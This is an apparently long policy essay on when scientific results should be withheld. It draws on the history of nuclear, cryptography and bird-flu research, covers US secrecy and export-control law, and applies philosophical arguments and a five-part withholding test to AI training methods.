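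*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth, includes Fermi among the foreign-born physicists who drove the early efforts to restrict publication. But the letters and interviews that Weart collected show that Fermi resisted those efforts for more than a year. Breit's system succeeded where Szilard's had failed partly because France was collapsing and war seemed close. It also required less, since it didn't need agreement from anyone abroad and it dealt with the credit problem from the start.

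### Whether secrecy slowed anyone

Weart thinks the carbon measurement may have been the most important secret. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's figure suggested that carbon, in the form of graphite, would work. German physicists later measured too much absorption in graphite, gave up on it, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published his figure.

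That now seems less likely. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and concluded that German graphite really was too impure. American manufacturers had found an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of even ordinary coke for making steel. Another German physicist found the impurities within three months of the discouraging measurement. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurities but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

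Fermi's secret figure was also too low, probably because of errors in his experiment. It matched a value that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had already predicted, so publishing it would have encouraged the Germans but given them little new information. News that the Americans had found a way to make pure graphite could have been more useful to them, but by then the German army had handed its nuclear project to a civilian ministry.

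Secrecy also did little to keep Soviet physicists from studying chain reactions. The historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* that the Soviet Union had a strong community of physicists working along the same lines as their Western colleagues. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee in Britain, published a paper on how to calculate the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction, though he had wondered whether he should. He and Otto Frisch then built on it in the secret memorandum that started the British bomb project, and two Soviet physicists used the same paper for their own calculation.

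Spies later gave the Soviet Union much of what the journals left out. A British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it at first, partly because the head of Soviet intelligence suspected a trick. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory, passed on details of the design that the Soviet Union followed in its first bomb. Holloway believes that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without this help, but more slowly.

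The Soviet bomb project's biggest problem after the war was a shortage of uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get enough. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them mining or searching for uranium. The American general in charge of the wartime bomb project claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies, but the Soviet Union found large deposits in eastern Germany. The Soviet project's scientific director estimated that a 100-ton stockpile Soviet scientists found in Germany saved them about a year on their first reactor. No comparable estimate exists for any delay caused by the secrecy of the journals, and the effects of secrecy and scarcity are hard to separate.

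### What the empty journals gave away

A sudden stop in publication can reveal secret research. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist then in the armed forces, searched foreign journals for work on fission and found that British, American and German scientists had stopped publishing it. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) recounts that he concluded they must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, who "promptly" started a Soviet program. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes a series of letters to scientists and officials.

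Flyorov was right about the British and Americans, but his letter may not have changed anything. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. Holloway traces the Soviet decision of September 1942 to intelligence about German work and to a directive that another physicist drafted. Moscow had also learned far more from its spies than it could have from an absence of papers.

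The silence was also public knowledge in America. A wartime item in TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

A whole subject disappearing from the journals is more revealing than one missing paper. Breit's practice of releasing harmless papers reduced this problem but couldn't remove it. An AI company faces a similar risk if it publishes regularly on one topic and then stops. But the largest companies have now cut back on publishing in so many areas for commercial reasons that outsiders can't easily tell which gaps are significant.

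### Secrets by law

After the war the US Army wanted to relax the restrictions. In a 1946 statement quoted by APS News (2024), the Army said it wished to make useful scientific and technical information "generally available" where this wouldn't endanger national security. Congress was meanwhile writing much stricter rules for the information that remained secret. In April a committee added a "draconian secrecy provision" to the atomic energy bill, according to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013).

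The Atomic Energy Act became law in August 1946. It created a category called restricted data, which covers information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Read literally, the act applies even to a private citizen who works out such information from library books. The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, America's wartime partner, which tested its own bomb in 1952.

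In 1979 the government went to court under the act to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had written it using public sources and interviews. The editors wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons. In March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He was reluctant to censor the press but thought a mistaken ruling for the magazine might be irreversible.

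The government dropped the suit in September, after a newspaper in Wisconsin published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher who had independently assembled much of the same information. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. Higher courts never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. By suing, the government had told readers that Morland was close to the truth, which they couldn't have learned from the article alone.

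### Cryptography: the secret discovery and the public one

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a different key that unlocks it.

In a toy version, the recipient needs to keep secret only two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and a private power, 7. The recipient publishes the product of the primes, 33, and a public power, 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the private power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private power. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

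James Ellis, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997 and seems to have made little use of it in the early years. Researchers in American universities made the same discoveries independently. By 1974, IBM researchers designing the US government's encryption standard had also discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack codes. They kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects American ones.

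| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principle of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The method in the toy example | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

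These are among the few cases where rediscovery time can be measured directly. The times vary widely, and they probably understate how long secrets last, because the table can't include secrets that outsiders haven't yet found.

### The NSA and the academics

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that its members might break the law on arms exports by discussing cryptography at an international conference. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the NSA said it had not asked him to write. Martin Hellman of Stanford consulted the university's lawyers and gave his conference talk anyway. On their advice, he presented work by two of his students himself, because Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student. At MIT, Ronald Rivest had offered to send a copy of his team's paper to anyone who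 mailed him an envelope. The university held back the copies for several months while it checked the law.

Officials also used secrecy orders, which the wartime patent office had issued widely. In 1978 the government imposed one on an encryption device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, then withdrew it within months after protests. That year Justice Department lawyers advised that requiring scientists to get a license before publishing their ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional.

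The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. He complained publicly that open research could make foreign codes harder to break and American ones easier, and he asked for a dialogue with academics. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send papers to the NSA before publication, though they would be free to ignore the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary review would damage research, and that open work helped the country protect its own data.

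Many researchers did send in papers, and the NSA rarely objected. But one person could defeat the arrangement, a weakness Joliot-Curie had also seen in Szilard's. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on new encryption methods. A reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Publishing public-key methods made possible much of what people now do online. Web browsers use them to set up secure connections with banks and shops, and computers use them to check that a software update comes from its maker. Openness also exposed bad ideas. Merkle and Hellman had proposed a public-key system based on a different mathematical puzzle, and in 1982 Adi Shamir showed how to break its basic version. If the system had stayed inside one organization, its users might have trusted it for much longer.

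The harm is much harder to measure. Criminals and foreign governments also gained strong encryption, and the NSA can't reveal which messages it failed to read as a result. Inman's fear was reasonable, and it probably came true in part. But if he had succeeded completely, the public would have lost benefits that nobody in 1977 could have listed. The foreign agencies he worried about might also have found the methods themselves, as GCHQ had.

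### Asilomar

At first, biologists restricted experiments but not publication. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Some leading scientists opposed formal restrictions, including James Watson, who had signed the letter but now wanted the halt to end. Most participants agreed to resume the research, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged riskier, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, after the feared accidents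 did not occur.

The Asilomar organizers concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. Openness helps prevent accidents because every laboratory needs to know the safety rules and the evidence for them. Asilomar therefore offers little guidance about deliberate misuse. It does show that researchers can sometimes agree to stop work when the pause is short, they know one another, and they all expect to be allowed to continue. Many of the researchers at Asilomar also depended on government grants, so the NIH could enforce the rules that followed.

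### Two verdicts on bird flu

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams submitted papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams had produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could change this way in nature, so that health agencies could watch for it.

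The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding. The journals took it seriously but wanted the government to give researchers with a legitimate need access to the full papers. No system for this existed, and officials could not build one quickly.

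Fouchier had already described the main finding at a conference in September, so the board was trying to protect only the details, which are a data hazard in Bostrom's terms. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause eventually lasted a year. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

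The board met again in March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members had heard more about the public health benefits, and had learned from the new drafts that the altered viruses were less dangerous than early reports had suggested. The US government had also just announced a policy for spotting risky experiments earlier. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been arranged to produce the result officials wanted. Both papers appeared in full within months.

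The board may have been right both times, since it had better information in March. But both votes came after the work was finished, when the only choices left were to publish, cut or suppress the papers. No misuse of the papers has come to light, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because misuse would probably be rare and its origin hard to trace.

### From reviewing papers to reviewing experiments

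Since then, the American government has mostly tried to intervene before an experiment begins. It paused funding for some virus research in 2014 and replaced the pause in 2017 with a review of grant proposals. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy requiring scientists and their institutions to identify risky projects at the proposal stage and watch for new risks as the work went on. They had a year to prepare.

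On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that went further. It told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research funding for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September without a replacement. Until one takes effect, the order's suspension remains the main federal restriction, and scientists have to use its broad definition to work out which projects it covers.

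These rules are enforced through federal funding, so they barely reach companies that pay for their own experiments. To address this gap, the order called for a separate strategy for research without federal funding.

### Classify it or leave it open

The United States also has a general rule for research it pays for, which grew out of officials' fears around 1980 that Soviet agents were collecting military technology from American universities and conferences. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to investigate. In 1982 the panel reported that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

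The Corson panel thought most university research should be open and some should be classified. Between them it saw a small gray area that might justify limited restrictions, but only if a technology met four conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic research and use.
- It had direct military uses.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
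- The United States was the only source, or other countries with the technology controlled it just as strictly.

Much AI research today would plausibly meet the first two conditions, with China in place of the Soviet Union, but it would often fail the fourth because Chinese developers publish advanced methods and model weights themselves.

President Reagan's directive of September 1985, NSDD-189, left out the gray area between open and classified research. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), said that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government had to classify the work. Where possible, agencies were to decide whether classification was needed before awarding a grant, so that scientists would know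 the terms before they began.

The directive contained an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". A 1985 editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called the directive a milestone, while *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that a careful reader could find a loophole for renewed control. The directive has nevertheless lasted, and a copy was attached to a 2008 memorandum on the Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research*.

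The rule applies to federally funded research at universities and laboratories, so it doesn't cover most research at AI companies. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily restrict. Like Bright and Heesen, the directive classifies research by whether people share it. A university team that developed the cost-halving method with a federal grant could normally publish it, while a company that kept the same method secret would be doing proprietary research, which the rule doesn't protect.

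### Export controls and published work

Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technical information abroad. In the United States, they also restrict what people may tell foreigners inside the country. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

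Under the Commerce Department's rules, unclassified information is generally free of export controls once it is published for anyone to obtain and pass on, though some encryption software remains controlled. Fundamental research gets similar treatment. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), written for the university's staff, says NSDD-189 was meant to free such research from deemed-export restrictions. Researchers can lose this protection by accepting a sponsor's limits on publication, and Congress can also narrow it. COGR, an association of American research universities, complained in an information sheet that Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites, from the Commerce Department's control to that of the State Department, whose rules are stricter.

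Cryptographers found the limits of the exemption in the 1990s. The government investigated Philip Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet, then dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which people could export freely and scan into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to post his own encryption code online, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that code can be protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in 2000, before the court issued a new decision.

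Other countries have different rules. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his bird flu paper to *Science* in the United States. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. He and his employer challenged the requirement, arguing that the work was basic research, but a court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court later set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, which left open whether the paper had needed a license.

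In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI weights for the first time, as part of a larger rule on advanced chips. A developer would have needed a license to send a closed model's weights to most countries if training the model took more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any open-weight model was then known to have used. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best open ones.

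A developer would therefore have needed a license to send its weights to one laboratory in India, but not to publish them for the whole world. This follows from a longstanding view that the government can't usefully control public information and has little constitutional power to stop people from publishing it, though it looks absurd if the aim is to prevent harm. The drafters also seem to have expected most companies to keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons.

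The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and replace it. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with friendly countries.

### How AI compares

AI resembles each of the three fields in some ways, and no single precedent fits it.

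| Feature | Nuclear physics, 1939–1945 | Cryptography | Pathogen research | AI capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able actors | A few laboratories, then a few states | Anyone with the mathematics and a computer | Many trained laboratories | Few can train the largest models, many can test new methods |
| Scarce material | Uranium and large plants | None | Samples and secure laboratories, in part | Advanced chips and electricity |
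| Civilian value | Large, but years away | Very large | Large, for vaccines and surveillance | Very large and immediate |
| Rediscovery time | Weeks for the first results | 2 to 16 years in known cases | Very short for H5N1, since two teams had similar results at once | Months for some released capabilities, unknown for hidden methods |
| Employers of the researchers | Universities, then governments | Governments, universities and companies | Mainly universities and public institutes | Mainly private companies |

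The number of people able to do the research best explains why the physicists' committee worked and the cryptographers' review did not. Breit could reach nearly every American fission researcher through a few journals, but anybody with a computer could study cryptography. Frontier AI falls between these cases. A dozen companies could in theory agree to withhold a training method, but academics can find compact methods such as Muon with far fewer chips than those companies have, and companies in rival countries have their own reasons not to join.

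Governments can also limit danger by controlling scarce supplies, and this is where AI most resembles nuclear physics. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips much as it once tried to control uranium. But a published training method can weaken chip controls by letting a country do more with the chips it has, whereas a physics paper could not stretch a country's supply of uranium in this way. If export rules limit a country to 50,000 advanced chips and it learns to train models with half the computation, those chips can do the work of 100,000. Governments that rely on chip controls therefore have a reason to care about efficient training methods, even though the methods contain nothing about weapons.

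Civilian value is a reason to share AI methods. In 1940 almost nobody outside physics lost anything when physicists stopped publishing fission papers, because nuclear power was still years off. Cryptography's largest uses came long after the dispute over publishing it, which is a warning about withholding general-purpose knowledge. A cheaper training method is also general-purpose, and hospitals and small companies could use it at once. A recipe for making one kind of virus more dangerous is much narrower, so withholding it does less harm.

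The history of cryptography and nuclear physics is not a reliable guide to how soon others will rediscover a secret AI method. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 within months, but differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years even though many able people studied codes. This may be partly because o1's customers could see what it did, while outsiders could not see that IBM had designed its cipher to resist differential cryptanalysis. If so, a method that makes a product visibly better will usually spread sooner than one that only lowers the company's costs.

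Who employs the researchers may matter most for policy. The NIH could enforce its rules on DNA because it paid for much of the research, and NSDD-189 also works through grants and contracts. A government doesn't have that leverage over a company that funds its own AI research. It would need something closer to the Atomic Energy Act, which covers private work but raises constitutional questions that the *Progressive* case did not resolve. Szilard, Inman and the biosecurity board were also trying to restrain researchers who wanted credit for their results. Many AI companies already keep their best methods secret for profit, so they may cooperate with officials who want secrecy but will resist those who want disclosure.

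## When withholding is justified, and who should decide

Szilard, Inman and the biosecurity board all asked scientists to give up some of their freedom to publish. Whether such a request is reasonable depends partly on what that freedom is for.

### What scientific freedom protects

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion is a mistake even when the opinion seems false. It may turn out to be true, or partly true, and people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them. But Mill accepted limits when words lead directly to harm. He thought a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker could deserve punishment for saying the same thing to an angry mob outside a dealer's house.

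Mill's discussion of poisons is closer to the problem of dangerous research. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he wrote, the state could ban it. Because poisons also have useful purposes, he preferred a warning label and a register of who bought them and why.

In *Scientific freedom*, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt (2010) observed that people often appeal to the freedom of research without giving a reason for it, and he examined two possible reasons. Wilholt (2012) adds a third, based on personal autonomy. People need knowledge to choose and pursue their own goals, so nobody should stop them from looking for it. Wilholt thinks this does little to justify the freedom of publicly funded scientists, because public roads also make people freer, yet nobody demands a freedom of road building.

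Another reason for freedom of research is that nobody knows in advance which approach to a problem will work, so a society learns more by letting researchers try many. Wilholt thinks this argument supports a free choice of methods better than a free choice of topics. Under this argument, the freedom is also worth no more than the knowledge it produces.

Wilholt's remaining reason is that citizens need scientific knowledge to form sensible political opinions, so those in power shouldn't be able to steer research towards the results they want. He applies this to governments and to other actors with similar power. The largest AI companies might qualify, and if so, the argument counts against a developer that blocks a paper for making its product look bad. It is a much weaker argument against withholding a training recipe, since voters can judge AI policy without knowing the formula for an optimizer.

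Wilholt doesn't consider any of these reasons absolute. He thinks an appeal to scientific freedom should start a public debate and never end one.

### When research should not be done

In *Unacceptable Images*, the first chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a discovery with only terrible uses. Researchers learn that cooking the right combination of broccoli, bananas and bluefish causes an explosion far larger than the one at Hiroshima. He thinks even people with great faith in science might agree that scientists should leave this subject alone.

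Kitcher's main argument concerns research that could hurt people who are already worse off. Suppose scientists study whether members of a disadvantaged group are naturally less suited to certain jobs. The evidence is likely to be unclear, and a careful reader would give the claim about a 50 percent chance of being true. But because of old prejudices, most people will treat it as almost certain and withdraw support from programs that help the group. If the evidence points the other way, hardly anything will improve. Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do such research, because the group can expect only to lose from it.

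Kitcher still opposes a ban, because people would assume that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth. He doesn't expect scientists to restrain themselves either, because those drawn to the subject will find reasons to think his argument doesn't apply to them. *Two Millian Arguments* replies that free critical dialogue, as the philosopher Helen Longino describes it, could deal with Kitcher's problem without restricting research.

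Kitcher was writing about research on race and sex, but his doubts about self-restraint apply to AI developers too. A company that wants to publish an impressive result, or to keep a profitable one secret, can easily persuade itself that doing so is also the safest choice.

### Responsibility for what others do

Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, rejects some scientists' claim that they only produce knowledge and that other people are responsible for how it is used. Someone who sets fire to a field in a dry summer is reckless if he knows the fire may spread and doesn't care, and negligent if he never thinks about the danger. Either way, he is to blame when his neighbor's house burns down, even though he didn't intend it.

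Some jobs excuse people from ordinary duties. A defense lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes, because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Douglas points out that no such system exists for science. Creating one would require overseers who followed each project closely and could change it at every stage, which would leave scientists with very little autonomy. Scientists therefore have to think about the harm their work might do or let somebody else make their decisions.

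The researchers doing the work are often the only people who can foresee the harm. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Hans Bethe investigated whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. He found that it could not, but nobody outside the project could have asked the question in time.

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, compares knowledge with other tools that have good and bad uses. Most people expect a company that sells weapons, or cleaning chemicals that can also be used to make illegal drugs, to consider what its customers might do. Douglas argues that scientists need a special reason to be exempt. He separates this question from whether the state should restrict science, since a researcher may have a legal right to publish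 a paper and still be wrong to do it.

Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, apply similar reasoning to publication. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that adding one gene to a mousepox virus had accidentally made it so deadly that it killed even vaccinated mice. Someone with access to smallpox might try the same technique on it.

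Miller and Selgelid consider free inquiry a human right, but one that the right to life can override. They imagine a researcher who finds an easy way to make a microbe as contagious and deadly as smallpox. They argue that she should tell only the people who can develop a vaccine or treatment, at least until one is widely available. But they don't think a general fear of terrorism justifies censorship. In their view, anyone who wants to suppress a result has to explain what is dangerous about that particular result.

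### A test for withholding

These arguments suggest five conditions for withholding a result on the ground that it is dangerous:

1. Publication could cause serious harm, such as many deaths, and more harm than it would prevent.
2. There is a plausible route from publication to the harm. Someone can say who would use the result, how, and what else they would need.
3. Withholding would make a real difference, given how soon others would find the result and what defenders would do in the meantime.
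4. No milder measure would reduce the danger enough.
5. Someone without a stake in the decision has examined the result and agrees.

The US biosecurity board already uses a standard much like the conditions about harm and route. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* quotes the board's definition of worrying research, which covers results that people could "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Miller and Selgelid similarly distinguish results that people could use immediately to do harm from those that would need much more research first. Neither is easy to apply, because nobody knows exactly what an attacker is planning.

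The requirement that withholding make a real difference follows from the earlier calculation about rediscovery, in which delay reduced the danger only if defenders could use the time. Milder measures include Mill's label and register, and the advice in *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* that researchers consider whether another approach would bring similar benefits at less risk.

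Kitcher's doubts about self-restraint are one reason outside review is needed, and the effect of secrecy on judgment is another. In *Secrets* (1983), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that secrecy weakens judgment by shutting out criticism, so that people hold on to mistaken beliefs. A developer that secretly decides its research is dangerous loses the criticism that might show the research is harmless. If it wrongly decides that a secret project is safe, nobody outside can correct the mistake.

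A result can pass this test one year and fail it the next, once a defense exists or someone else has published it. Each decision to withhold therefore needs a review date.

### Two methods compared

The test gives different answers for a cheaper training method and for a method that finds flaws in software.

| Condition | Method that halves training costs | Method that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|
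| Serious harm | Possible, through many later uses | Likely, for example through attacks on hospitals |
| Plausible route | Long, since the user must still train a model and then misuse it | Short, since the user runs it on a program and attacks the flaws it finds |
| Real difference | Only if someone uses the delay to reduce the danger | Yes, if software makers fix flaws during the delay |
| Milder measure | Hard to find if the method is a short formula | Warn software makers first and publish later |
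| Review without a stake | Difficult, because the method is commercially valuable | Easier, because independent security specialists can test it |

Suppose the second method finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and the programs' makers can fix 100 a week. If attackers don't discover the method for ten weeks, a ten-week delay gives the makers time to fix every flaw. If attackers discover it after four weeks, 600 flaws remain instead of 1,000. The test therefore supports a delay, but not permanent secrecy, because programmers keep writing new software and need the method to check it.

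Withholding the training method is usually unjustified. The method would help hospitals, universities and honest companies as well as criminals, and saying that it might speed up AI doesn't explain how it would cause harm. But withholding it could be justified in some circumstances. Suppose tests show that a model costing $20 million to train can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, that several hostile groups can afford $10 million but not $20 million, and that health agencies need a year to prepare. Publishing a method that halves the cost would put the model within those groups' reach, and a year of secrecy could prevent an attack.

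People who fear losing control of advanced AI may object that the test is biased against them. They expect the danger to come from hundreds of advances together, so no single paper will have a clear route to catastrophe. A developer could address this weakness by applying the test to a whole class of results, such as every method that makes training much cheaper. That would catch dangers that build up gradually, but it would also withhold many harmless results, and it would make little difference unless competitors did the same.

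Relaxing the requirement for a plausible route would be worse, because any developer could then justify keeping any useful method secret by mentioning human extinction, and outsiders could not tell a good reason from an excuse. Someone who wants to withhold a whole class of research should at least have to say what would happen during the delay and what evidence would end it.

### If it is too dangerous to publish, why sell it?

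A developer that withholds a method as too dangerous often uses the same method to build a product. Critics can reasonably ask why the method is safe enough to make money from.

The developer's best reply is that selling access gives it control that publishing would not. It can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account. Someone who trains a model with a published method can leave out these safeguards, and nobody can take the method back. This reply is fairly strong if the feared harm is misuse. But customers can sometimes get around the safeguards, and competitors may copy the model by distillation or learn from the product that a method like this exists.

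The reply fails if the developer is worried about a race to build advanced AI. A successful product attracts investors and pushes competitors to move faster, whether or not the developer publishes the method behind it, so a developer with this worry has a reason to hold back the product as well. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Deploying for that reason was consistent with its reason for not publishing, but a developer can follow such a policy only while it is willing to let others determine how fast the technology advances.

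Developers also argue that somebody less careful would lead the field if they stopped. A careful leader can study the most capable models, influence regulation and spend some of its revenue on safety. But every developer can say this and, as Bostrom warned, most will believe it. Arms makers similarly argue that a customer would have bought from somebody else. That may be true in a particular case, but a company that profits from the sale is badly placed to judge.

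This argument is also in tension with secrecy. If competitors would soon sell equally capable systems anyway, withholding the method may not prevent much harm. If they wouldn't, the developer's own product is advancing the frontier. A developer can resolve this tension only by showing that competitors would reach similar capabilities by a different or more expensive route, so that publishing its method would still add to the danger.

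Even when all these replies fail, it doesn't follow that the developer should publish, since it could instead remove the inconsistency by not selling the product. But a developer's fear of publication is less credible if it never affects the developer's commercial decisions.

### Whether commercial advantage is enough

Most companies want to keep their secrets because the secrets are profitable, and don't claim that they are dangerous. The question is whether profit is a good enough reason to withhold them.

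One defense of withholding a method is that it belongs to the company that paid for the research, and nobody else has a right to it. This has some force, because people don't normally have to hand over whatever would be useful to others. But the company probably built on published work such as the transformer, and on the training its researchers received at universities. Ownership also doesn't entitle a company to hide the danger its property poses to others, which is why a carmaker may keep its manufacturing process secret but may not conceal that the brakes fail.

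The other main defense of withholding is that companies would do less research if they had to give away the results. Evidence from genes and patents suggests that this defense is strongest when a discovery is expensive and secrecy is the only way to profit from it. Many training methods fit that description, since patents protect them poorly. The defense is weaker when academics could have developed the method for little money, or when the company would earn enough from a few months' lead.

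The public's interest in the risks that a company creates weighs against these defenses. Bok argued that individuals may generally keep personal secrets without giving a reason, but that powerful organizations need more justification for theirs because outsiders may suffer from abuses they can't see. Miller and Selgelid write that commercial secrecy in private biotechnology may keep a dangerous discovery from terrorists, but it also prevents the public from learning that the company has made it. They suggest that society may therefore need more oversight of industrial research.

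Commercial advantage alone can therefore justify keeping an ordinary training method secret, as long as the secret doesn't hide a risk to other people. A company that does this doesn't have to pass the five-part test, but it shouldn't claim that the secrecy protects the public. Commercial advantage doesn't justify hiding evidence that a model is dangerous, because the people at risk need that evidence, though not the training method, and have no other way to get it.

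Safety methods are a harder case. In 1959 Volvo introduced its patented three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use the design for free. Volvo gave up a possible advantage, but the drivers of other cars became safer. An AI developer with an effective way to stop models from deceiving their users would face the same choice. It would have a strong moral reason to share the method, since a competitor's deceptive model could hurt people who never chose to use it. But if the method is also much of what makes its product better, a law that simply required disclosure might discourage developers from looking for such methods. A government could instead pay for them, much as Szilard wanted to compensate young physicists for papers they withheld.

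### The unilateralist's curse

Even when every researcher has good intentions, a group can be much more likely to publish something dangerous than any one member is. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each of several people can act alone in a way that affects everyone.

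Suppose 20 groups have discovered the same dangerous method. Each considers the risks honestly and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that none makes this mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 percent. To bring this down to 5 percent, each group would need to reduce its own chance of error to about 0.26 percent.

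The curse resembles a problem in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field without knowing how much oil it contains, the highest bidder is likely to be the one that overestimated the amount most. Similarly, the group that publishes is likely to be the one that underestimated the danger most.

Bostrom and his coauthors suggest several remedies. The groups can share their information before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can consider that its decision matters only if the others have chosen not to publish, which is evidence that publication is a mistake. They can also agree to follow the majority or leave the decision to an institution.

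The reverse problem arises when any one reviewer can block publication. Suppose the method is harmless and 20 reviewers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 64 percent.

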